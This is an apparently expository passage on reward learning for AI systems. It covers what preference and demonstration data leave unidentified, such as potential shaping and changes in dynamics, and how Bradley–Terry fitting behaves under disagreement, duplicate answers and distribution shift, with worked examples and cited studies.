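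Reward models for language models give a simple example, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores. If annotators only compare answers to the same prompt, a developer could add 5 to every score for one prompt and subtract 3 from every score for another without changing the choices the formula predicts. This is harmless when the system only picks the best answer to a given prompt. It can cause harm when the system influences which prompt comes next, for instance by asking the user a question, because the arbitrary amounts then count towards the total score it optimises.

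### Moving reward from one step to another

In tasks with several steps, an agent usually maximises a *discounted* total, in which a reward that arrives $t$ steps later is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$ and an agent goes left to A or right to B, then leaves, which ends the task. The table shows the true rewards beside a set that a learning algorithm might have fitted.

| Step | True reward | Fitted reward |
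|---|---|---|
| Go left | 1 | −8 |
| Go right | 0 | 0 |
| Leave A | 0 | 10 |
| Leave B | 0 | 0 |

Going left is worth 1 under the true rewards and −8 + 0.9 × 10 = 1 under the fitted ones. Going right is worth 0 under both. An agent that maximises either total goes left, so nobody could tell from its choices which rewards it had.

Now suppose going left leads to B instead. The true totals are still 1 and 0, but the fitted totals are −8 and 0, so an agent with the fitted rewards goes right. The −8 made sense only because it offset the 10 at A.

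The fitted table is an example of *potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed in 1999. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state $s$, with zero for the end of the task, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ to

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Along a path $s_0,s_1,\dots,s_n$, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once at the same discount, so only $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The first term is zero at the end of the task and approaches zero on an endless path. The total reward of every path from $s_0$ therefore changes by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, and the best policy stays the best. In the example, $\Phi(A)=-10$ and the other potentials are zero.

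The reversal above is consistent with Ng, Harada and Russell's proof that shaping preserves the optimal policies under any dynamics, because their formula has a separate reward for each destination. For going left and arriving at B, it gives 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1, which is correct. The fitted table has only one number for going left, and that number is based on the old destination. Adding a separate entry for "left, arriving at B" would not have solved the problem by itself, because nobody made that move during training and the data would not have constrained the entry's value.

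### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general way to decide whether such ambiguity matters. Let $f(R)$ be the data that a source would produce, in unlimited quantity, if the true reward were $R$. Let $g(R)$ be whatever the developer wants to compute from the reward, such as an optimal policy. The data are sufficient for that use if, for every pair of reward functions,

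$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\ \Rightarrow\ g(R_1)=g(R_2)$$

So the developer doesn't need to find the true reward if every change to the reward that leaves the data unchanged also leaves the result unchanged.

Besides potential shaping, another important change is *S′-redistribution*, which moves reward among the possible destinations of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. If an action leads to C or D with equal probability, a reward of 4 at C and 0 at D has the same average as a reward of 2 at each. Skalse and colleagues derive the following results about these changes for each source of data, assuming a fixed environment.

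| Unlimited data of this kind | Changes to the reward that the data cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| Choice frequencies of an expert who takes better actions more often, by a known formula | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Noisy comparisons of complete paths from a starting state | Shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, and any change to unreachable steps |
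| Noisy comparisons of path fragments of any length | Changes to impossible steps only |
| Error-free comparisons of path fragments | Changes of scale and changes to impossible steps, plus some other order-preserving changes in some environments |

Annotators who sometimes make mistakes reveal more about the reward function than annotators who never do. If people prefer the better fragment 73% of the time in one pair and 95% of the time in another, we can infer the size of each reward gap from those frequencies. A perfect annotator always picks the better fragment, which reveals only the order. Inferring the gaps requires the mistakes to follow the assumed formula exactly, and real mistakes may not.

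Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider rewards used in the same environment where the developer learned them. They show that every reward that fits data of the kind in the table's first row ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. A reward fitted only to data on optimal actions has the right best policies but may rank the others wrongly. That could matter in practice, since training often stops before reaching the best policy.

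### When the dynamics or the discount change

Skalse and Abate also prove that these guarantees do not extend to other environments. Suppose the expert acted under transition probabilities $\tau_1$ and the developer will use the reward under $\tau_2$. If S′-redistribution under $\tau_1$ leaves the data unchanged, and $\tau_2$ differs from $\tau_1$ anywhere, then there are two rewards that fit the data equally well but have different optimal policies under $\tau_2$. The first condition holds for all three standard models of expert behaviour.

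They illustrate this with a slippery grid, on which an agent that chooses "right" moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and likewise for the other directions. The first reward function gives 1 for any move with a rightward component and −1 for any move with a leftward one. The second gives −1 for a move straight to the right and 2 for a diagonal move to the right, with the signs reversed for leftward moves. On the slippery grid, the average reward under both functions is 1 for choosing "right", −1 for "left" and 0 for "up" or "down". If the grid stops being slippery, all moves are straight, so an agent with the second reward goes left while an agent with the first still goes right.

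A similar theorem applies when the discount changes. If potential shaping at discount $\gamma_1$ leaves the data unchanged, and the agent's actions have some influence on where it goes, then no amount of that data can guarantee the right optimal policy at a different discount $\gamma_2$. In the two-action example, with left leading to A as it did originally, the true total for going left is 1 at every discount, but the fitted total is $-8+10\gamma$, which is negative when $\gamma$ is less than 0.8.

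How far apart can two such rewards be? Comparing their entries directly would be misleading, because the true and fitted tables above have very different entries and are equivalent in the original environment. Skalse and Abate therefore define a family of distances, which they call STARC metrics, that ignore harmless differences. The calculation first removes whatever shaping and redistribution can change. One way to do this is to pick any policy $\pi$, write $V^\pi(s)$ for its expected total from state $s$, and replace each reward by the average over destinations of

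$$R(s,a,s')-V^\pi(s)+\gamma V^\pi(s')$$

It then rescales each result to length one and takes half the ordinary distance between them, which gives a number from 0 to 1.

For the two-action example, let $\pi$ choose left or right at random. When left leads to A, both tables turn into 0.5 for left, −0.5 for right and 0 for the other steps, so the distance is 0. When left leads to B, the true table still gives these numbers, but the fitted one gives −4 for left and 4 for right. After rescaling, the two are opposites and their distance is 1. The worst-case loss from optimising one reward when the other is the true one is small if and only if the distance is small. But the distance is specific to one environment, and computing it requires the true reward, so it is mainly useful in experiments where researchers already know the true reward.

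For any true reward and any change in the dynamics or the discount, the rewards that fit the data include some that are as far apart as this measure allows.

This concerns what the data can guarantee, and it doesn't imply that every fitted reward fails after a small change. Suppose going left leads to B with probability $q$ and to A otherwise. The fitted total is then $1-9q$, so the preference reverses only if $q$ exceeds 11%. A table with −899 for going left and 1,000 for leaving A fits the original data just as well, but it reverses at 0.11%. A fitted reward is more fragile the more reward the fitting procedure has moved between steps, so a procedure that favours small numbers would avoid the worst cases. The theorem on dynamics also assumes that rewards can depend on the destination. Without that freedom, S′-redistribution disappears and potential shaping is the main remaining ambiguity.

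### Scoring progress as if it were the goal

No person would choose the −8 or the 10, but people naturally make a related error when they credit a step with the good things that usually follow it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes this as mixing *terminal goals*, which people want for their own sake, with *instrumental goals*, which they want for what those lead to. The 0.5 for a caught error in the coding principal's value table may mix the two, if part of it comes from expecting somebody to repair the program.

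Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes, gives a formal definition. Let $r(s)$ be the true reward in a state and $V_*(s)$ its long-run value under the best policy. A proxy $\hat r$ conflates the two to degree $\beta$ if, apart from a constant and a positive factor,

$$\hat r=(1-\beta)\,r+\beta V_*$$

Van Roy's counterexample shows that even a little conflation can do harm, although it only adds credit to states that are good to be in. The example has three states. An agent spends most of its time in a common state, which gives no reward and is hard to leave. When it leaves, it enters an intermediate state with a reward of −1 per step, where it can stay or move on to the goal. The goal gives a large reward $M$ and returns the agent to the common state. The objective is the average reward per step.

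Suppose that $M$ is 1,000 and that leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average. A full cycle then takes 102 steps and yields a total reward of 999, or 9.8 per step. The long-run value of the intermediate state is about 979 higher than that of the common state, because the agent has finished the long wait and is one step from the goal. With $\beta=0.05$, the proxy gives 0 in the common state, 48 in the intermediate state and almost 1,000 at the goal. Under the proxy, completing cycles yields about 10 per step, while staying in the intermediate state yields 48. The agent therefore stays there permanently and gets a true average reward of −1, the lowest possible. With these numbers, any $\beta$ above about 0.011 has the same effect. Van Roy states the general theorem that, however small the degree of conflation, a large enough $M$ and a slow enough exit from the common state produce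 this outcome.

Using the same values as potentials would have been harmless in this environment. Adding $V_*(s')-V_*(s)$ to the reward at each step gives the agent credit only once, when it enters the intermediate state, while the conflated reward gives that credit again at every step the agent stays there.

Learning from comparisons can unintentionally conflate the reward for a step with the value of where it leads. The usual method assumes that annotators judge a clip of behaviour by its *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within the clip. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) contrast a car speeding towards a wall with a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second. If a developer fits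 a partial-return model to choices like these, the rewards for the steps absorb the value of where each clip ends. Van Roy describes an agent that learned the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from human comparisons and stalled at the top of a ladder it had to climb on the way to a key.

Knox and colleagues propose modeling choices by *regret* instead, which is how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best available ones. They prove that unlimited preferences generated this way identify a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. Preferences generated by partial return can fail to do so in several situations, such as when the clips are a single step long. In comparisons they collected from people in a grid-world task, the regret model predicted choices better and led to better policies.

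The regret model assumes that annotators can recognise a good decision, and it doesn't solve the problem of changed dynamics. Regret depends only on how actions compare with the best action in the same state, and potential shaping doesn't change those differences. Both tables in the two-action example would therefore explain the same regret-based choices.

### What a second environment reveals

In the two-action example, observing the expert once after the change would have shown that the fitted table was wrong. Amin and Singh build on this idea in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They separate *representational* ambiguity, which no experiment can remove and which they consider superficial in some ways, from *experimental* ambiguity, which a learner can remove by choosing the right environments to observe. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*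 (2017), Amin, Jiang and Singh extend the approach to a series of tasks, aiming to generalise to new ones.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly how much one environment leaves open. They consider rewards $f(s,a)$ that depend on the state and the action but not on the destination, and an expert who maximises reward plus $\lambda$ times the randomness (entropy) of the policy. Given the expert's policy $\pi$ and the transition probabilities $T$, any choice of a function $v$ yields exactly one reward that explains the behaviour:

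$$f(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

There is thus one free number for each state. Because $T$ appears in the formula, a second environment with different transition probabilities restricts $v$.

Let the unknown rewards in the two-action example be $l$ and $r$ for going left and right, and $a$ and $b$ for leaving A and B. With $\lambda=1$, the expert goes left 73% of the time in the original environment, which implies that $l-r+0.9(a-b)=1$. The fitted table satisfies this equation. In the environment where left leads to B, the fitted table predicts that the expert goes left 0.03% of the time, but the expert again does so 73% of the time. Combined with the first equation, this implies that $l-r=1$ and $a=b$. An expert who acted in the original environment but discounted at 0.5 would provide the same information, because 0.5 would replace 0.9 in the equation.

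*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this reasoning into a test. For each action $a$, the test places the matrices $I-\gamma_1T^1_a$ and $I-\gamma_2T^2_a$ side by side, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $T^1_a$ and $T^2_a$ hold the transition probabilities in the two environments. It then stacks the results for all actions. Two experts identify the reward up to an added constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank $2|S|-1$, where $|S|$ is the number of states. In 100 trials with randomly generated environments of 18 states, the rank was always the required 35. On a grid of 100 squares, observing experts under two levels of random movement, or under two discount factors, was enough to identify the reward up to a constant.

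Some rewards fail the test no matter how many experts there are. This happens whenever the state includes something that changes independently of everything else, such as the weather. A bonus for sunny days doesn't change any decision, because decisions don't affect the weather. Assumptions about the form of the reward can remove the ambiguity. In a 400-state economic model of a firm's investment, Rolland and colleagues could not identify the reward without such an assumption, but they recovered it exactly once they assumed it was a weighted sum of three known quantities.

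Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) point out in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that passing the rank test is not sufficient in practice. Suppose that in the second environment left leads to B only 1% of the time. In principle, the two observations still imply $a=b$. But the expert would now go left 73.1% of the time under the true rewards and 71.3% under the fitted ones, and it would take roughly 2,400 observed choices for that gap to reach two standard errors. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the difference between environments by *principal angles*, which generalise the angle between two lines to higher dimensions. The larger the relevant angle between the two experts' transition laws, the better the recovered reward transfers.

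These results assume an expert who discounts exponentially or not at all. Behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, giving a reward $t$ steps away a weight such as $1/(1+t)$. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a person who receives a reward of −1 for buying a gym membership, −16 for exercising a step later and 30 for the benefit a step after that. Beforehand, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the person buys the membership. A step later, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so they don't exercise. Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of such agents does not in general contain enough information to identify the correct optimal policy.

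### How much does a developer need to identify?

One can reasonably object that a principal wants good behaviour and doesn't need the true reward values. Skalse and colleagues make this point too, and the framework with $f$ and $g$ rests on it. An unknown scale or a bonus for sunshine is harmless. Potential shaping is also harmless if the system will only ever run in the environment that supplied the data.

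Rolland and colleagues show that the objection also applies in new environments. Observing experts in two environments is enough to recover a reward that gives the right policy in a third, if observing an expert in the third would not narrow down the reward any further. They tested this on a grid where wind pushes the agent, so the reward cannot be fully identified. After they had observed four experts under different wind patterns, observing more did not narrow down the reward further, and the recovered reward produced the right policy under a new pattern.

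Which observations are enough still depends on where the reward will be used next. The two observations in the two-action example showed that $l-r=1$ and $a=b$. A table with 1 for left, 0 for right and −5 for leaving either place satisfies both equations, and it ranks the actions correctly as long as every route has two steps. If going right instead ends the task immediately, the true totals are still 1 and 0, but this table gives 1 − 4.5 = −3.5 for left and 0 for right, so the preference reverses again. A developer could use Rolland and colleagues' condition to detect this, but checking it requires the transition probabilities of the new environment.

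*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that chooses which environment to watch the expert in next. After a first round through the available environments, it picks the one expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. The paper proves a bound on the loss in any of those environments, which shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. For other environments, the bound has a second term, which comes from aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveals. More demonstrations in the available environments cannot reduce this term.

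In a test on 100 random mazes, a version of the method that skipped the first round needed 20 demonstrations to match what cycling through the mazes achieved with 100. It often chose mazes where no goal could be reached. If an expert wanders at random in such a maze, this shows that the squares within reach are all worth the same.

In another experiment relevant to the objection, Villin and colleagues trained several methods on 100 demonstrations from sets of ten environments that differed to varying degrees, then measured the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments. The loss was 0.126 when the learner chose the training environments and 0.196 when it cycled through them. A reward learned in only one environment had a loss of 0.244, worse than the 0.200 from copying the expert's behaviour without inferring a reward. This happened even though the conditions were favourable, with only 20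 states per environment and an expert that fitted the assumed model exactly.

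## Why do fitted rewards depend on which answers were compared?

The fitted rewards discussed so far explained their data perfectly, but so did other rewards. With human comparisons, sometimes no single set of scores reproduces everyone's choices. The fitted reward is then a compromise that depends on which answers people compared, even if the developer collects unlimited data.

Suppose the assistant can answer a question in three ways. A is brief, B is detailed and clear, and C is detailed but rambling. Sixty percent of the annotators want a brief answer and rank the three A, B, C from best to worst, while the other 40% want detail and rank them B, C, A. If they compare only A and B, 60% choose A, and the Bradley–Terry model gives A a score 0.41 higher than B's.

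Now the developer adds C, and annotators compare the three pairs equally often. The fitted scores are 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C, so B ranks first.

| Comparison | Actual share | Share the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 60% | 42% |
| A preferred to C | 60% | 78% |
| B preferred to C | 100% | 82% |

B has a higher total win rate than A, even though nobody changed their mind about the two. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, for a total of 1.4, while A beats each of the others 60% of the time, for a total of 1.2. No set of scores could match all three win rates. A beats B and C equally often, so B and C would need the same score, yet every annotator prefers B to C.

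### The fit minimises an average error

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what Bradley–Terry fitting does with such data. For a single prompt, let $p(i\succ j)$ be the share of annotators who prefer answer $i$ to answer $j$, and let $w_{ij}$ be the share of all comparisons that involve this pair. Apart from a constant that doesn't depend on the scores, the loss equals

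$$\sum_{\{i,j\}} w_{ij}\,D\big(p(i\succ j)\,\big\|\,\sigma(r_i-r_j)\big),\qquad D(p\,\|\,q)=p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The error $D$ is zero when the predicted share equals the actual one, and it grows as they move apart.

If some set of scores makes every term zero, the fit predicts every compared pair correctly whatever the weights, and the choice of pairs affects only how much data it needs. If no such scores exist, fitting increases errors on rare pairs to reduce errors on common ones. In the example, suppose the other two pairs are compared equally often. Then A comes first if more than half of all comparisons are between A and B, and B comes first if fewer than half are. The same tradeoff occurs when perfect scores exist but the network can't represent them. In both cases, the fitted reward is the best approximation for the mix of pairs in the data, and a different mix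 would produce a different reward.

Xing (2026) shows in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that one set of scores can fit exactly if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

Annotators who agree about everything can still fail this test if some differences are easier to notice than others. In Xing's example, three answers have true values of 2, 1 and 0, but the difference between the second and third is much more obvious than the other differences. With one set of numbers, annotators choose the first answer over each of the others about 60% of the time, and the second over the third 88% of the time. The majority chooses the better answer in every pair, but a reward table fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks the second answer above the first.

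Xing also applied the test to 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of language models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. Even the best scores left 4.2% of the squared log odds unexplained, compared with the 2.5% that chance alone would leave on average (p = 0.008). The misfit is small, since the best scores lose only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, and some of that is noise. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the evidence weakened to p = 0.06. The votes pool many prompts and people, so the misfit on a single contentious prompt could be much larger.

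### Hidden context and the Borda count

The developer in the three-answer example doesn't record which annotators want brevity. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such information *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model. It could be the annotator's identity, the criterion they applied, or the day of the week.

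They prove that, when all pairs are equally common and each answer can have any score, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their *Borda count*. This is the average rate at which an answer beats the others, and it takes its name from a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that also covers unequal sampling. Suppose the developer draws both answers in each pair independently, choosing answer $j$ with probability $D(j)$. At the best fit, a small change to any one score leaves the loss unchanged, which gives

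$$\sum_j D(j)\,\sigma(r_i-r_j)=\sum_j D(j)\,p(i\succ j)$$

The right-hand side is the Borda count of answer $i$, weighted by how often each rival appears. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of $r_i$ for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

In practice, $D$ usually reflects the language model that writes the candidate answers. With the three answers above, A's weighted Borda count exceeds B's only if C makes up less than a fifth of the candidates. If the model writes C, the rambling answer, a quarter of the time, the fitted reward favours B, the detailed answer. If a later version writes C a tenth of the time, the reward fitted to the same annotators' choices favours A, the brief answer.

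Some developers replace the split vote on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting. Halpern and colleagues note that this amounts to a different voting rule, Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many rivals each one beats by majority. Under that rule, A comes first with or without C, because it beats both B and C.

These results assume that each answer's score can be set independently, but the scores in a real reward model depend on shared parameters, which can make the problem worse. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, when a reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, the fitted reward can rank one answer above another even if every annotator prefers the second.

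The Borda count also doesn't measure how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants, most of whom have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose including the information lowers utility by 1 point for 80% of users and raises it by 10 points for the other 20%. Including it raises average utility by 1.2 points, but users prefer the answer without it in 80% of comparisons, so the fitted reward is higher for leaving it out.

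Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any method of turning comparisons into scores will, for some populations, rank answers differently from their average utility, even with unlimited comparisons. The ranking does match average utility if hidden context only adds independent noise of the same kind to every answer and the noise meets a mild condition. Random mistakes by annotators are therefore fairly harmless, but disagreement that affects some answers more than others can make the ranking differ from average utility.

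### Near-duplicate answers

Language models often write several versions of the same answer. Suppose the candidates are A, C, and four versions of B that annotators like equally. A now beats the other five answers at rates that sum to 3.0. Each version of B scores 2.9 (0.4 against A, 1.5 against the other three versions, and 1.0 against C). Adding paraphrases of B has moved A back into first place.

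In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) call a fitting method *robust to approximate clones* if the change in scores from adding a near-copy of an existing answer shrinks to zero as the copy gets closer to the original. They prove that the standard fit, with the usual penalty on large scores, lacks this property. Their alternative weights each answer by the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other candidate, and weights each comparison by the product of the two answers' weights. Near-duplicates therefore split roughly one answer's weight between them. If A, B and C each started with a third of the weight, the four versions of B would share B's third, and B would again come first.

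The proof that this method is robust assumes that each annotator values similar answers similarly, and that the data contain every pair of answers, with win rates that match those of the whole population. In practice, annotators may see each pair of generated answers only once.

Procaccia and colleagues relaxed the last assumptions in a small experiment. They used GPT-4o mini to write descriptions of Paris and to simulate three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under the standard fit, descriptions of romance had the highest average reward until the researchers added near-duplicates, after which descriptions of art averaged higher than those of romance. Under the weighted fit, the averages barely changed. The experiment used one prompt and no human annotators, and Procaccia and colleagues say it doesn't show how often near-duplicates cause problems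 in practice.

Halpern and colleagues point out that the weights also depend on how the developer measures similarity and on what counts as a possible answer. B ranks first if rambling answers occupy a third of the space of possible answers, but A ranks first if they occupy a tenth. The method keeps the ranking stable when somebody adds copies, but it can't establish that the original ranking was right.

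### How much average utility can be lost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the cost of fitting one score to a varied population. They define *distortion* as the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the trained policy, in the worst case. They assume that every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that a user prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u_i-u_j))$. The number $\kappa$ is the same for everyone, and a higher value means more consistent choices. The bounds below are for a single prompt and unlimited data, with

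$$L(\kappa)=\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

| Method | Worst-case distortion |
|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per user | At least $L(\kappa)$, which is about 5 when $\kappa=10$ |
| Standard fit, with no limit on how far training moves the policy | At most $L(\kappa)^2$, and at least about $\kappa$ when $\kappa$ is large |
| Standard fit, with the policy kept near the starting model | Can grow exponentially with $\kappa$, or without bound for some ways of pairing answers |
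| Nash learning, with or without such a limit | Exactly $L(\kappa)$ |

The exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the answers people compared and those the system can give. As a numerical example of the construction that Gölz and colleagues use, let $\kappa$ be 10. Almost all users value answer Z at 1, X at 0.1 and Y at 0, but one user in 5,000 values Y at 1 and both X and Z at 0. On average, X is worth about 500 times as much as Y. Suppose nearly all comparisons are against Z. X and Y both almost always lose, but Y's few supporters nearly always choose it. As a result, Y wins 2.5 times in 10,000 and X wins 2.2 times, so Y gets a higher score than X.

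This does no harm if the system can give answer Z, which has the highest score. But if the starting model almost never writes Z, and training keeps the system close to that model, the system in effect chooses between X and Y, and it picks Y. The example is extreme, because Z must appear about 21,000 times as often as X or Y in the comparisons. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether the loss can be exponential when the compared answers come from the starting model itself.

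*Nash learning from human feedback* uses win rates directly, without scores, to find a policy that no other permitted policy beats on average. In the three-answer example, it would choose A however common C was, because A beats each of the others by 60 to 40. It achieves the best possible worst-case bound, but it can still leave a minority badly off. For example, it would omit the Pell Grant information because 80% of users prefer that.

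### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, in which the reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each answer. One version predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for a normal distribution, and another predicts a probability for each of several fixed scores. In the normal version, the loss when an annotator prefers $a$ to $b$ is

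$$-\log\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Comparisons can reveal this spread because an answer that divides people wins a middling share of the time against both good and bad answers. For the three answers above, the normal version can match all three actual shares as closely as one likes. It gives B and C narrow spreads and A a very wide one, and it puts A's mean about a quarter of A's standard deviation above the other two means. Ranking by mean then puts A first, while ranking by a low percentile puts B first. The wide spread indicates that people differ most on A relative to the others, which a single score would not show.

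Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Annotators had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half, but the reward models were not given the criterion used. The researchers then gave the models pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to *jailbreak* prompts, which people write to trick a model into giving harmful help.

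| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Fixed-scores version | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed-scores version, ranked by 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Ranking by the first percentile roughly halved the single-score model's failure rate but lowered accuracy by two points. The improvement came from penalising answers with a wide spread, since the fixed-scores version did worse than the single-score model without that penalty. In the normal version, the penalty reduced failures from 30.5% to 20.3%. The test measures only which prepared answers the reward models ranked higher, and an assistant trained with those models could behave differently.

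The spread can also serve as a warning that a dataset mixes conflicting criteria. Siththaranjan and colleagues compute

$$r^2=\frac{\text{variance of the mean scores across answers}}{\text{that variance}+\text{average variance within answers}}$$

A low $r^2$ means that hidden context accounts for much of the variation. In the normal version, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data but only 0.53 for the mixture. In the fixed-scores version, the values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Because the same helpfulness data gave 0.89 in one version and 0.63 in the other, no particular value indicates a problem by itself, and a developer would need a comparable dataset as a reference. The warning also depends on the sample including people who disagree. If every annotator wanted brief answers, the spread would not indicate that later users might want detail.

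*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) supports the idea that predicted spreads can reflect real disagreement. It reports that its predicted distributions had several peaks more often for answers on which human ratings were more divided. But not all disagreement comes from stable preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) separates real differences in preference from answers people give without having a view and preferences they form on the spot. Asking the same person again helps to tell these apart, because answers given without a view tend to change.

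### What other data can repair

A developer who knows which answers the system will choose between can give more weight to comparisons of those answers. In the example with X, Y and Z, weighting the comparisons by how often the starting model writes each answer would rank X above Y. But training changes what the system writes, so the right weights change too.

Weighting the comparisons can't help with a preference that none of them tests. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that the English answers of 21 language models matched only 41% of people's preferences on two broad dimensions of values. When a model wrote four answers independently, on average only 15% of the sets included one that leaned towards traditional values. Asking for four answers that represent diverse values raised this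 to 60%.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to train models towards each end of the two dimensions, with GPT-4o choosing the answer that better fitted the target value. Models trained on choices between independently written answers beat the originals only slightly more often than chance, while those trained on choices between deliberately varied answers won about 70–90% of the time. Varied answers reveal more preferences, but adding new candidates can also reorder the old ones, as happened with C.

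Other problems require more information from each annotator. If people split evenly between two answers, they could all be indifferent, or half could strongly prefer one answer and half the other. A single choice per person can't distinguish these cases. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that identifying different types of annotator requires rankings of at least three answers. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons from each annotator are enough under some assumptions about how preferences relate to the answers' features.

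Response times might help measure the strength of a preference. Xing analysed 31,854 trials in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Their choices carried almost no information about the size of the difference, but their response times carried some, falling from an average of 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. The experiment did not use written answers, where length and reading speed would also affect response times.

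The most direct fix is to give the reward model the hidden context as an input, much as giving easy and hard questions separate table rows removed the need to average them. If the input includes whether a user wants brevity, the model can rank A first for 60% of people and B first for the other 40%. It then matches every choice in the data, whichever pairs the developer samples.

A single set of scores shared by everyone can't always match a group's preferences, however much data it is fitted to. Suppose three equal groups rank the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If each pair is compared equally often, all three answers get the same score, and the model predicts an even split on every pair. If one pair becomes more common in the data, the scores start to favour the answer most people prefer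 in that pair.

When everyone must receive the same answer, the principal has to decide what makes a good compromise. In the original three-answer example, majority rule favours A, while a rule that avoids giving anyone their last choice favours B. The comparisons don't record how much each group cares, so they can't determine which of the two has the higher average utility.

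## How do learned reward models behave beyond their training data?

Once in use, a reward model must also score prompts and answers that were not in its training comparisons. Users bring new topics, languages or formats, and training changes what the policy writes.

### Unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar answers

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested changes in prompts and answers separately in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They translated texts, their summaries, or both into French, Spanish and German, and checked how often an open-source reward model trained on English data still scored the better summary higher. Calibration error here is the average gap between the model's confidence in its choices and its accuracy.

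| Translated | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Prompts | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| Answers | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar answers lowered the reward model's accuracy more than unfamiliar prompts did. LeVine and colleagues then inserted, deleted and replaced random words. The model's confidence was least reliable when they changed the answers only slightly, because accuracy fell faster than confidence and the model became overconfident. When they changed the answers heavily, confidence fell too, and calibration was better than on clean text. Even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than the researchers expected, which suggests that the model judged summaries largely without reference to the text they summarised.

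They also proposed a detector for unfamiliar inputs that needs only the scores $r_0$ and $r_1$ of the two answers:

$$E=-\log\left(e^{r_0}+e^{r_1}\right)$$

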